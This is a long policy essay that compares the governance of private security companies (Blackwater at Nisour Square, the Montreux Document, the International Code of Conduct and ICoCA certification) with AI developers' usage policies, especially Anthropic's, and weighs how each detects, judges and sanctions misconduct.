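# Private Security Company Codes and AI Usage Policies: What Certification, Complaints and State Support Achieved, and What Would Carry Over

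## Why rules written into contracts were not enough

Private military and security companies (PMSCs) sell armed guarding, military support, training and related services. After the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US State Department hired several of them to protect its diplomats there. Its contracts and the embassy's firearms rules set out when a guard could shoot. In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, one of these firms, killed civilians at a Baghdad traffic circle. Over the following years, governments, companies and civil society groups supplemented such contracts with a shared system, including an International Code of Conduct and an association that certifies companies and hears complaints.

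AI developers also govern by contract. A usage policy is a developer's rules on what customers may do with its models, and customers accept it along with the terms of service. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish one. The system that grew up around security companies is a hybrid mechanism, in which states, companies and civil society share in making or enforcing rules, and public law or public purchasing backs private commitments. Usage policies mostly lack that public backing. The Baghdad case shows what can be missing when rules rest on a contract alone.

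### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded near a US diplomat whom Blackwater was guarding. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described what followed in *United States of America v. Nicholas Abram Slatten* (2017). Raven 23, a Blackwater support team, had orders to meet the diplomat's escort at a checkpoint. The shift leader ignored the orders and took the team's four armoured vehicles to Nisour Square, a traffic circle, intending to lock it down. The guards and Iraqi police stopped the traffic.

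Two or three minutes later, witnesses heard shots. Two Iraqi police officers went up to a white Kia sedan with a hole in its windscreen and found the driver with a bullet wound in his forehead. One officer waved at the convoy to stop shooting. When the car rolled forward, the guards fired heavily into it, killed the passenger and set the car alight with grenades. They then shot at people south of the square who were running or hiding. One guard reported incoming fire over the radio, but others in the team could not find an attacker. A member of the convoy saw a Blackwater guard shoot an Iraqi who had his hands up. By the time the vehicles left, the guards had killed or wounded at least 31 civilians.

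JURIST's *Blackwater settles last lawsuit in 2007 Baghdad shooting incident* (2012) put the number of deaths at 17, of which the FBI judged 14 unjustified, but US prosecutors used the figure of 14.

### Who could punish the guards

Iraq could do very little because foreign contractors were immune from arrest, detention and court proceedings there for anything they did under the terms of their contracts. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), the US-led body that governed Iraq after the invasion, had set out this immunity in a revised Order 17 in June 2004, in its last days in power. Only the "sending state", the government that supplied the contractor, could waive the immunity, and it had to do so expressly and in writing.

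The immunity covered only acts within the contract. Blackwater's contract allowed only defensive fire, so a victim's lawyer could have argued that an unprovoked shooting was not protected. But the same order let the sending state certify that its contractor had acted within the contract, and Iraqi courts had to treat that certificate as conclusive. The United States, which was both the sending state and Blackwater's customer, did not allow Iraqi courts to try the guards. Iraq's government banned the company instead.

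That left American courts, whose authority over the guards was also in doubt. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 let US prosecutors charge civilians who worked for the Department of Defense or its contractors with crimes committed abroad. In 2004, after another department's contractors took part in abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, Congress extended the Act to contractors of any federal agency, but only to the extent that their employment related to supporting the Defense Department's mission overseas. Blackwater's guards worked for the State Department, and they argued that the Act did not cover them. Army witnesses testified for the prosecution that Blackwater had taken over convoy duties, which freed platoons for other work, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this argument. On that reasoning, the Act would probably not cover guards who protect diplomats in a country with no US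 military mission.

The client's own inquiry also hindered the prosecution. Right after the shooting, State Department officials required the guards to give statements. Prosecutors may not use compelled statements against the people who made them, and in 2009 a judge dismissed the case because it relied on them. The appeals court revived it in 2011. A new team of prosecutors took the case to a new grand jury, and in October 2014, seven years after the shooting, a jury convicted four men. Nicholas Slatten received a life sentence for murder. Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard each received 30 years and a day, almost all of it a mandatory term for using firearms in a violent crime.

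In 2017 the appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten because the jury at the joint trial had not heard a co-defendant's statements that he, not Slatten, had fired first. It also held that the 30-year minimum was cruel and unusual punishment in these circumstances. In September 2019 Judge Royce Lamberth resentenced Slatten's three co-defendants to 180, 168 and 151 months, saying that "we hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square*, 2019). Slatten was convicted again and received a second life sentence, without parole (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting*).

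On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2020) stressed the men's earlier military service and said the lead Iraqi investigator may have had ties to insurgents. Iraq's foreign ministry protested. One survivor, whom the guards had shot four times, said he no longer saw why he had bothered travelling to testify.

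The victims could also sue, which brought slightly better results. In January 2010 the company settled seven lawsuits over Nisour Square and other shootings. The Los Angeles Times, in *Iraqis settle lawsuits over Blackwater shootings*, reported one wounded man's account that the company would pay $100,000 to the family of each person killed and $30,000 to each person wounded. He also said the victims' lawyers had warned them they might otherwise get nothing. A last group sued in a North Carolina state court after a federal judge held that nonresidents had no right to sue in federal court over injuries abroad. JURIST reported that they settled confidentially in January 2012. Because all these suits were settled, no court ruled in them on what a security company owes the people its guards shoot.

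### The customer as supervisor

The State Department had the contractual power to discipline Blackwater long before Nisour Square. Evidence of how it used that power comes mainly from a 2007 memo by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Additional Information about Blackwater USA*. The memo reads as a case against the company and the Bush administration, but its counts come from Blackwater's own incident reports, which the company had no reason to inflate.

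Between January 2005 and 12 September 2007, Blackwater guards fired their weapons in 195 incidents. They fired first in 163 of them (84%), although the contract permitted force only in defence. They usually shot from moving vehicles and drove on without checking whether they had hit anyone, so the reported total of 16 Iraqi casualties is almost certainly too low. The Deputy Secretary of State had told senators that officials reviewed every shooting, but the staff found no sign in the documents of such reviews, or of any attempt by the State Department to restrain the company.

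The department did help settle cases. On Christmas Eve 2006, a drunk Blackwater employee shot dead a guard of Iraq's vice president in Baghdad. The company flew him out of the country within 36 hours, with the department's knowledge and authorization. The embassy's chargé d'affaires first suggested paying the family $250,000. The department's security officials objected that such sums might tempt Iraqis to get themselves killed, and the family was offered $15,000. One official wrote that the department wanted to resolve the killing "so we can continue with our protective mission". After an earlier shooting in Al-Hillah, where the guards had tried to cover up a bystander's death, the department asked Blackwater to pay $5,000.

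As far as the staff could find, no guard faced a penalty worse than losing his job. Blackwater had dismissed 122 people from the State Department contract, including two who had fired inappropriately at Iraqis and four who had embarrassed the company in public.

The defensive-fire clause was a sound rule, and a stricter State Department could have enforced it by withholding money or replacing Blackwater. DynCorp and Triple Canopy also guarded US diplomats in Iraq, and between January 2005 and April 2007 they reported 102 and 36 shooting incidents to Blackwater's 168. They worked in other cities, so the comparison is rough, but management probably mattered. Yet all three companies fired first in more than half of their incidents, which suggests that the department tolerated the practice everywhere. It had reason to, since it had paid Blackwater more than $832 million from 2004 to 2006 and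 needed its guards to move diplomats around the country. The people with a strong interest in strict enforcement were Iraqis on the road, who were not parties to the contract.

### Legitimacy and enforcement

Enforcing a rule means detecting a possible breach, judging whether the conduct broke the rule, and imposing a sanction that leaves the offender worse off. Before September 2007, detection depended on the guards' own reports, the customer who judged their conduct wanted the work to continue, and the sanction was dismissal. The criminal justice system later did all three jobs properly for one incident, but this took twelve years, and a pardon then cancelled the sanction.

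Legitimacy depends on who had a say in the rules and whether the rules work. Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, often call these input and output legitimacy. Iraqis had no say in the State Department's contract, and an occupying authority had written Order 17. The rules also failed to protect them. Rules can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A company might write good rules alone and enforce them well, while a large and representative committee might write rules that nobody follows. Any replacement for bare contracts needs testing for both kinds, which matters for AI developers because their best argument is usually that their rules work.

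### How an AI usage policy works

In Iraq the customer wrote rules for the seller, whereas AI developers write rules for their customers. The risk is also reversed, because the developer worries that a buyer will use the model to hurt someone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which governs use of its Claude models and took effect on 12 November 2026, is a detailed example of such rules.

Anthropic writes the policy and can change it. It revises the text every year, citing new model capabilities and feedback from customers, and gave five weeks' notice of the current version in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Customers can influence the rules. The previous year's *Usage policy update* narrowed blanket limits on political content to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, explaining that users had found the old limits an obstacle to policy research and civic education.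 Misuse also leads to changes. The 2026 revision gathered scattered bans on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, after Anthropic had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run them. Anthropic may consult whomever it likes, but the policy gives outsiders no formal part in the decision.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is binding by contract, because the company's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include it and people accept those terms by using the service. The policy defines a "user" as anyone who submits input to Anthropic's products. That includes businesses that build on Claude, customers who reach it through a cloud provider, and the end users of other firms' products, some of whom may never have heard of Anthropic.

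The rules prohibit some uses of Claude for everyone, including designing weapons, tracking people without their consent, battlefield management, and suggesting whom the police should arrest. They allow other uses on conditions. A business that uses Claude to screen tenants, rank job applicants or decide insurance claims must have a qualified person review the recommendation before acting on it, and must tell the people affected that AI played a part. When Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Further guidelines cover chatbots, which must disclose that they are AI, and products for minors, among other things.

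AI developers are far better placed for **detection** than the State Department was. A team at Anthropic monitors use of the models, and automated safeguards block some outputs as they are produced. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks and scams to surveillance and weapons development. No one at the US embassy could watch a convoy in this way. However, Anthropic cannot see what happens outside its service. It can see that a landlord's software uses Claude to rank applicants, but not whether a qualified person then reviewed the ranking or whether the applicants were told that AI was involved.

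**Judgement** rests with the company. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allowed sanctions if Anthropic learned that a user had violated the rules. The current version requires only that Anthropic suspect a possible violation. That makes it easier to stop an attack in progress, but it also lowers the standard of proof in a process where the same company wrote the rule, gathers the evidence and decides the case.

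Anthropic can sanction users as a supplier would, by warning them or by throttling, limiting, suspending or ending their access. It commits to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and it shares intelligence about other operations where it thinks this appropriate. The policy does not provide for fines or compensation for victims. A customer who is cut off can look for another supplier, just as the people Blackwater dismissed could look for another employer. Losing access may seriously harm a criminal who needs a particular model, but it may be only a nuisance for a large company with several suppliers.

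Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract and its safeguards adequate. The 2024 text already included this exception. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish these contracts, so a person being watched by a government agency cannot tell from the public rules which restrictions apply to that agency. A developer's judgement also does not always prevail against a customer of that size. In 2026 the US Department of Defense penalised Anthropic for keeping its restrictions. Private customers have a narrower route, through which security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards in their fields.

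Contract rules are weakest at protecting outsiders. Suppose a landlord rejects a woman's rental application on Claude's recommendation, with no human review and no disclosure. Anthropic requires both to protect people in her position, but if the landlord ignores the requirements, she will probably never find out. If she does, the policy lists an email address for reporting outputs that seem inaccurate, biased or harmful. It doesn't mention reporting what a customer did with an output, and Anthropic does not commit there to investigate, answer her or reach a decision she could challenge. Contract law seldom lets outsiders enforce an agreement. The policy also sets out no appeal for a user whose access Anthropic cuts off, though that user at least has a contract to argue from.

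She may still be protected by housing or discrimination law, which applies whatever the policy contains, and she may have a court in her own city. The Iraqis whom Blackwater shot had to turn to a court in North Carolina. The gap that a usage policy leaves is therefore widest where the law is weak, where the victim lives in another country, or where the customer is the government itself.

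## The Montreux Document: what states agreed to

Governments began discussing how to control security companies before the Nisour Square shooting. In January 2006 Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, brought together officials from the countries most affected. Seventeen governments adopted the final text by consensus in Montreux, Switzerland, on 17 September 2008, a year and a day after the shooting. No state signed it as a treaty.

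*The Montreux Document* (ICRC, 2009) has two parts. Part One contains 27 statements of international law that already applied in 2008. Part Two contains 73 good practices, which states are not obliged to follow. Both parts sort governments by their relation to a company. The hiring state (officially the "Contracting State") pays for its services, the host state ("Territorial State") is where it works, and the home state is its country of nationality. If a company registers in one country but runs its business mainly from another, the second country is its home state, which makes it harder to escape regulation by registering elsewhere.

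### The law that already applied

The 17 governments wanted to correct a belief, common at the time, that contractors worked in a legal vacuum. A government keeps its international obligations when it hires a company, and it cannot contract out some jobs, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. Hiring, host and home states must all do what is in their power to make companies respect the laws of war. They must have laws that punish grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, such as the wilful killing of a civilian. They must also search for suspects of any nationality and either try them or hand them over for trial.

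The companies themselves have only the few duties that national law gives them, because the laws of war bind the parties to a conflict and individual people. A guard can therefore commit a war crime, and a director can be liable for failing to control him.

A state that hires a security company is responsible for what the company's staff do if they belong to the state's armed forces or a group under its command, exercise governmental authority that the law has given them, or act on the state's instructions or under its effective control. The ICRC's explanatory notes describe such cases as exceptions. At Nisour Square the shift leader had ignored his orders, so it would have been hard to argue that he was following American instructions. Victims could have argued that guarding diplomats is an exercise of governmental authority, but the notes mention only criminal justice and, more tentatively,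 prisons. If that argument had failed, the United States would still have had to investigate, but it would not have owed the victims reparations itself.

### Vetting by three governments

Vetting, the check on a company's record before a government lets it work, appears among the good practices for all three kinds of state.

Before awarding a contract, the hiring state should assess whether the company can do the work lawfully (practice 2). It can ask about earlier services, get references from former clients, and look into the owners and senior staff. It should also consider past conduct "within available means" (practice 6). There should be no reliable record of the company's involvement in serious crime. The company should have checked its own staff, particularly those who carry weapons, and should not have lost an earlier contract for misconduct. A company with a bad record can still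 pass if it has dealt with the misconduct properly, for example by cooperating with the authorities, disciplining the people involved and, where appropriate, compensating the injured.

The host state should make nearly the same check before it authorises a company (practices 28 and 32), except that a revoked licence is what counts against the company. A country at war may have no working ministry to do this, so it is allowed to rely on information from the hiring state. The home state should make its check before the company sells its services abroad (practices 57 and 60), but only if it has a licensing system, and practice 54 is only a suggestion to "consider" one.

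On paper, a bad company has to pass checks by three governments, but Blackwater might have faced only one government's checks in Iraq. The United States was both its customer and its home state, and Iraq could have relied on American information about the company. Because the document makes an allowance for companies that have dealt with past misconduct, an official who wanted to keep Blackwater could also have accepted its dismissal of the man who killed the Iraqi vice president's guard, and the small sum it offered the family, as an adequate response.

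Other practices correspond closely to what went wrong in Iraq. Hiring states should have officials on site with the authority to oversee the work, and monitoring bodies that can investigate independently. They should be open about incidents and the sanctions that followed, and be able to fine companies or exclude them from later contracts. When they negotiate immunity with a host state, they should make sure victims still have a remedy. They should also consider extending their criminal law to serious crimes that contractors commit abroad. If the United States had extended its law in this way, prosecutors would not have had to argue that Blackwater's guards were supporting the Defense Department.

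A government that did all this would supervise its contractors far better than the State Department did. But the 17 states wrote in the introduction to Part Two that no state is legally required to adopt any particular practice.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The 17 states included the industry's largest customer, the United States, and two countries where security companies were working, Afghanistan and Iraq. The others were Angola, Australia, Austria, Canada, China, France, Germany, Poland, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Iraq's part in the drafting gave the document more input legitimacy than the rules that had governed Blackwater. The organisers also consulted companies and civil society groups, but governments made the decisions.

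Any state can support the document by writing to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), and doing so creates no new legal duties. The FDFA's *Participating States of the Montreux Document* listed 60 states in July 2025, and its overview page, *The Montreux Document*, gives the current total as 61. The European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe also support the document.

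Most of this support came early. Thirty-four states had joined by the end of 2009 and 51 by the end of 2014, but only nine more joined over the next ten and a half years. Thirty-nine of the 60 are European and five are African. Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Turkey have not joined. Russia's absence is the most awkward because it was the home state of the Wagner Group, whose fighters served in several wars.

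### What changed afterwards

Joining requires almost nothing of a government, so its later conduct is a better test of its commitment. Switzerland led the process but had no licensing requirement for companies working abroad when the document was published. The push for one came from outside the Montreux process. In 2010 Aegis Defence Services, a British company that worked for the US Defense Department in Iraq and Afghanistan, opened an office in Switzerland. This set off a debate about licensing, as a Swiss official recalls in the Swiss FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*. A Swiss law has been in force since September 2015.

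Swiss companies must now declare security services they provide abroad, and the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) can review and prohibit them. The FDFA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 82 declarations from 21 companies in 2025, one new review and no prohibitions. Reviews peaked at 26 in 2019 and have not exceeded three a year since. The drop came a year before a narrower definition of what companies must declare took effect in 2021, and the figures are not enough to tell whether companies had become more careful or officials less strict. The law has some force, since Swiss prosecutors punished one person for failing to declare services, and in 2025 the ministry filed two criminal complaints, one partly over possible direct participation in hostilities.

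Cooperation among the supporting states has moved slowly. They have had a forum for exchanging experience since December 2014, but in 2025, 17 years after Montreux, it was still drawing up a list of the authorities that regulate security companies in each participating state. *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) was published by DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance that has worked closely with the forum. DCAF credits the document with a crucial role in setting standards, but finds that lawsuits against security companies are still too rare, and blames unclear jurisdiction, loopholes in national law and weak courts. Several of the 2008 practices address these problems. DCAF's sympathy for the document makes its account of how little has changed for victims more credible.

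### The UN talks

The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a group of experts, proposed a treaty that would have barred states from outsourcing certain functions, including direct participation in hostilities, intelligence work and the interrogation of detainees (*Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies*, 2011). The Montreux states had agreed to much looser limits. Apart from the few tasks that the laws of war reserve for state officials, they left each government to decide which services not to outsource, bearing in mind whether a job might draw contractors into the fighting.

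The UN Human Rights Council had by then set up a working group of governments to consider whether an international framework was possible. Russia voted for the group and Switzerland abstained (UN Human Rights Council, *Open-ended intergovernmental working group*). When the Council renewed the group's mandate in 2015, the United States abstained, while Sierra Leone and South Africa, which had both helped write the Montreux Document, voted in favour (UN Human Rights Council, *Renewal of the mandate of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2015)). The group held its last session in 2017 without having agreed on a text.

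A new group replaced it that year to work out the content of a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", so states could negotiate every article before deciding whether any of it would bind them. The group had a first draft by the time the UN Human Rights Council (2022) reported on its third session. A revised fourth draft, which Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025) dates to 5 March 2025, was the basis for talks that April. EU governments had a fifth draft by November, and the group discussed a revised version in April 2026.

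At that session, DCAF reports, some states objected that parts of the draft clashed with their existing international obligations or national law. Others feared the draft would unnecessarily burden companies operating lawfully. Outside critics want the instrument to cover more. Mosidze (2025), in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, found serious shortcomings in how the fifth draft deals with weapons. Privacy International, in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, points out that surveillance was a minor part of the business when the talks began in 2017 but is now central to it, and that the revised draft does not adequately cover it.

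The states had not agreed on a final text when DCAF wrote in July 2026. The Council's 2023 resolution had extended the group's mandate only to October 2026, so the talks needed another renewal to continue.

### Binding or non-binding

In its notes, the ICRC defends the choice of a non-binding text on the grounds that a treaty would have taken many years and that governments were deeply divided over security companies. The UN talks have proved it right about the time. The Swiss process took 32 months from the first meeting to the final text, while the UN groups have worked for 15 years without settling whether their text will be binding.

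Governments also had less reason to resist a non-binding text. The preface states that the document neither adds to nor alters their legal obligations, and that it does not endorse the use of security companies. Governments that relied on contractors could therefore accept the same text as governments that would have liked to ban them. The US State Department's legal adviser, John Bellinger, welcomed the good practices as "helpful and practical guidance". The Cato Institute's *Busting the Unaccountability Myth*, which quotes him, predicted that American approval would leave US companies little choice but to comply. That prediction was optimistic, because Washington remained free to decide which practices to impose on them.

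Governments face no consequences for ignoring the Montreux Document. States do not have to report on what they have done, no international body hears complaints, and victims cannot sue over a government's failure to follow a good practice. The long list of supporters is also less impressive than it looks, because they agreed to respect law that already bound them. Russia does not support the document, but its legal duties, including those under the Geneva Conventions, are the same as if it did.

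A treaty could oblige states to do what the Montreux Document only recommends. The most useful duty would be to let their courts try contractors for crimes committed abroad, and DCAF wants the UN instrument to clarify when courts can do this. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and the United States did not vote to continue the talks in 2015. If the large customers and home states stayed out, the new duties would fall mostly on host states, which are often the least able to enforce them.

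In 2008 the realistic alternative to the Montreux Document was probably no agreement at all. That justified accepting it then, but it is a poor reason to still rely on it in 2026. The ICRC hoped the document would become a basis for self-regulation by the industry, and in November 2010 companies began to sign a code of their own.

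## The International Code and the certification of security companies

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (the Code) sets rules for companies, while the Montreux Document deals with what governments should do. Switzerland gave DCAF the job of getting the Code written, and Anne-Marie Buzatu led the work there from January 2009 until companies began to sign in November 2010. She later published an insider's history, *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*.

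The industry had a large part in drafting the Code. The Geneva Academy, a law institute that supplied legal expertise, describes the Code in *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* as a collaboration between itself, industry members, the Swiss foreign ministry and DCAF. That list includes no human rights group and no country where the companies worked, although Buzatu describes a broader process in which sometimes hostile groups worked together.

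According to Buzatu, companies invited outsiders to regulate them out of self-interest. Shootings in Iraq and Afghanistan had damaged the whole industry's reputation, and companies had already tried writing their own ethical codes. In theory, bad companies would lose contracts and close. Buzatu points out that this only works if clients can find out how a company behaved in the past and agree on what counts as bad behaviour. But the State Department kept paying Blackwater even though it had the company's shooting reports, so information alone was not enough.

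The companies that signed also promised to help create measurable standards based on the Code, and an independent body to oversee them, within 18 months. The first standard appeared in 2012, roughly on time. The oversight body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA, or the Association), opened in Geneva in September 2013, 16 months late.

### What companies promise

ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), the current text, requires guards to take all reasonable steps to avoid using force. They may fire at people only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may not shoot a thief merely to protect property such as cargo. The company must write rules for the use of force within these limits and agree them with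 the client.

Blackwater's contract already had a similar limit on firing, but the Code goes further by barring companies from citing a contract, superior orders or a national emergency to justify serious crimes such as torture or summary executions. A company may not knowingly take a contract that directly and materially conflicts with the Code, and it must follow the Code even when the client's contract doesn't mention it.

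The Code lets companies guard, transport or question detainees only if a state has hired them to do so and their staff are trained in the relevant law. Otherwise, guards may hold someone only to stop an imminent attack, or after an attack or crime against the company's staff, its clients or the property they protect, and they must hand the person over to the authorities as soon as they can. The Code therefore allows governments to hire private interrogators like those at Abu Ghraib, and relies on its ban on torture to control what they do.

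The vetting rules are more demanding. Before giving someone a weapon, a company must check that the person has no conviction that casts doubt on their fitness for the work, no dishonourable discharge, and no earlier dismissal for a documented breach of the Code's principles. Applicants must give the company access to their employment records, including those from military and police service, and companies must keep personnel records for seven years. These rules make it harder for a dismissed guard to move straight to another company, as guards dismissed by Blackwater could. The check still depends on the first company having recorded the true reason for the dismissal.

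The company must hold an internal inquiry and write a report whenever a guard fires a weapon outside training, and after any injury, attack, criminal act or traffic accident. The inquiry must establish when and where the incident happened, who was involved, what led up to it, what injuries or damage followed and how the company responded. If a convoy shot at a car and drove on without checking for injuries or damage, as Blackwater's usually did, the company could not complete the report.

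The report goes to the client, and to the authorities only where the law requires it. The Association doesn't automatically get a copy. If a company reasonably suspects a crime such as torture or an extrajudicial killing, the Code requires it to tell both the client and the authorities of at least one of three countries: the country where the act happened, the victim's or the perpetrator's. The company chooses which, so an American company could report an American guard only to the client and the US authorities.

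Companies must also set up procedures for complaints and whistleblowers, and have enough insurance or money to pay for the injuries they can reasonably expect to cause. The Code "creates no legal obligations" beyond those that already exist, so none of this is directly enforceable in court. The Code gets legal force through contracts. Companies must write it into their agreements with staff and subcontractors, and a client can write it into its contract with the company. Buzatu sees such clauses as a new way to make international rules binding on private companies.

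### Who governs the Association

The Association has three groups of members: security companies, civil society organisations and governments. A government must already support the Montreux Document to join. A civil society organisation must be non-profit and independent of the other two groups. The Association judges this independence partly by who funds the organisation.

Each group elects four of the 12 directors on the board. The original wording of ICoCA's *Articles of Association* requires eight directors to vote for a decision, including at least two from each group, so three directors from one group can block any decision. In late 2025 one of the four government seats was vacant, so two governments could have blocked a decision.

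The general assembly, in which every member has a vote, uses the same principle. Changing the Code takes two-thirds of the members present in each group, so companies cannot loosen the rules through numbers alone, and governments and campaigners need the companies' support to tighten them. Anthropic can rewrite its usage policy by itself. Sorcha MacLeod (2015), a legal scholar, described the security-company scheme as self-regulation "plus".

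ICoCA's *The Board of Directors is the executive decision-making body of the Association* lists the current directors. The four company seats are allocated by region, and a professor in Beijing who has worked on China's security companies holds one of them. Hasan Alaraji, an Iraqi human rights campaigner with over 20 years' experience in Iraq, has held a civil society seat since December 2025. His is one seat in 12, but it is a gain in input legitimacy compared with Blackwater's contract.

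Giving every group a veto also lets any group stop the board from adopting resolutions by not turning up. According to the minutes of the board meeting on 20 April 2026 (ICoCA, 2026), fewer than two of the four company directors attended. The director for Europe, Didier Ranchon of the security company Amarante, had sent two alternates, but only directors count towards the quorum. The chair declared that the meeting could go ahead but could not adopt resolutions.

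Little was at stake that day. The board approved the minutes of earlier meetings subject to confirmation by email, and moved its discussion of committees online. It also considered whether to set stricter conditions for observers, after some directors raised concerns about an application from a client of security companies, and left that for a later meeting. Still, the original Articles set no easier majority for suspending a company than for other decisions. The board is supposed to have conflict-of-interest rules, which might keep a director from voting on their own company, but these would not help if the other company directors stayed away.

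### One company's route to a certificate

SGA Security guards property and moves cash in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and says it has a workforce of more than 19,000. The Association issued the company's current certificate, a renewal, on 1 October 2025 (ICoCA, 2025). Any company goes through the same steps to be certified, although one that protects ships would start from a different standard.

The company first needs a certificate from an outside auditor under a standard that the Association's board has recognised. There are three:

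- **ANSI/ASIS PSC.1** is an American standard for security work on land. It was a direct response to the Code's call for measurable standards, and the British government endorsed it in December 2012 for UK companies working in dangerous places overseas.
- **ISO 18788** is the international equivalent, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2015. SGA used this one.
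- **ISO 28007** covers armed guards on ships. Technically it is guidance for certification under a broader security standard, ISO 28000, and UKAS (2024), Britain's national accreditation service, notes that it does not cover maritime consultancy or training for governments.

PSC.1 and ISO 28007 were the first two standards the board took up for assessment, according to an announcement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website.

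All three are management-system standards. The auditor checks whether the company has the right policies, training, records and lines of command, and whether its staff follow them, but does not judge each thing a guard does. UKAS (2019) describes the audit process for PSC.1 and ISO 18788. The auditor and the company sign a contract that fixes which services, sites and regions the certificate will cover. Auditors then visit the sites, though they may visit only a sample where risks and management are similar. The audit team needs to know about firearms training, the vetting of guards, the handling of evidence after an incident, and human rights law. To cover human rights law, a certification body can use specialists, ordinary auditors it has trained, or both.

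In Britain, UKAS checks each certification body by examining its paperwork and watching it carry out at least one audit. UKAS then watches at least one more audit every year and reassesses the body every fourth year. ICoCA acknowledges many reports of certifiers selling certificates after weak checks, and sometimes with no audit at all. It therefore accepts only bodies accredited either for one of the three standards or for auditing management systems in general, and its own staff vet them before the board decides.

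Once a company has the outside certificate, it applies to the Association, which reviews its policies and procedures against the Code. This second check is needed because a general security standard can leave out things the Code requires. The board can ask for more information about how the company's work affects human rights, and the company must publicly declare that it intends to follow the Code. The Association's certificate is valid for three years, so SGA's runs until 30 September 2028.

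Each year in between, the company sends in a confidential written assessment of its own performance. The Association's staff also collect information from public sources. If something looks wrong, the executive director can order a visit to a company's operations unless the board objects. A member can also request a visit. In 2025 the Association carried out such a field review at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. If the board finds that a company has broken the Code, it sets a deadline for fixing the breach, and a company that misses the deadline faces suspension.

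Association staff did visit SGA in Kenya in March 2026, but to document its work for a series of case studies on good practice. They spent three days on this and held an award ceremony. Praising a company that does well is not improper, and case studies may teach others something. But staff who have just celebrated a company may find it harder to investigate it, and the Association is looking for sponsors to pay about £20,000 for each in-depth study.

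After three years a company must go through certification again. At the April 2026 meeting the staff reported that 17 companies in ten countries had recertified and that serious problems at this stage were rare. They attributed this to the companies having passed before and been monitored continuously since. That is plausible, although a lenient check would also find few problems.

### Affiliates, transitional members and certified members

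Not every company can afford or pass an audit, so the Association has two lower tiers. Affiliates accept its reporting and monitoring but have no vote and no deadline for becoming certified. Transitional members can vote but must become certified within a fixed time. The Association amended the Code in December 2021 to cover both members and affiliates (*Revisions to the Code*, 2021).

| | Affiliate | Transitional member | Certified member |
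|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in the general assembly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Not required | Required by a deadline | Passed |
| Yearly self-assessment and monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies on 1 November 2025 | 70 | 22 | 85 |
| Joined in the previous year | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The Association made NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, a transitional member, the middle tier, in August 2024. The company had passed a review of its policies and promised to get certified before 31 December 2026 (ICoCA, 2024). Members generally have up to three years to get certified, according to an Association factsheet (ICoCA, 2020).

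A company that misses its deadline loses its membership but may be eligible to become an affiliate, a status with no deadline. This keeps the company under some supervision, which is better than losing contact with it, but it also lets a company remain an affiliate indefinitely without ever facing an outside auditor. Staff told the board in April 2026 that some companies remain affiliates because they lack the capacity to get an ISO certificate or because none of their clients ask for one.

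The difference between tiers matters most to clients, who may see only the Association's name in a bid. The Code forbids companies to claim certification they don't have, but it doesn't stop an affiliate from truthfully advertising that it is part of the scheme.

### Growth or decline

The Association's annual report, ICoCA (2025), reported 177 companies at the start of November 2025 and growth of nearly 18% a year since 2022. By 20 April 2026 the total was 189, an annualized increase of about 15%. The legal scholar Asaf Lubin has nevertheless said that participation has declined.

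The disagreement is probably about the starting point. When the Code opened for signature in November 2010, 58 companies signed, and by September 2013 more than 700 had. Signing committed a company to the principles, but no association yet existed to check whether it kept to them. When the Association opened that month, joining meant paying dues and accepting supervision, and only about 135 companies joined at first. Working backwards from 177 members at the Association's own growth rate gives about 110 in late 2022, so membership seems to have fallen further before it recovered.

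Lubin's statement is correct by a wide margin if the baseline is the 2013 signatures, because the 189 companies of April 2026 are barely more than a quarter of that number. But most of the lost signatories had never done anything except sign. Some may have taken the Code seriously and gone out of business as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. Others presumably wanted to be on the list but did not want to pay.

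The number of certified companies is a better measure than either total, because certification is costly. The Association had certified 34 companies by January 2021 and 85 by November 2025, growth of about 21% a year. In April 2026 more than half of the 189 companies were certified, so there were at least 95. However, 70 of the 177 companies in the November 2025 total were affiliates. The other 107 were full members, fewer than the 135 or so companies that joined at the beginning, although the Association's certificate did not exist then.

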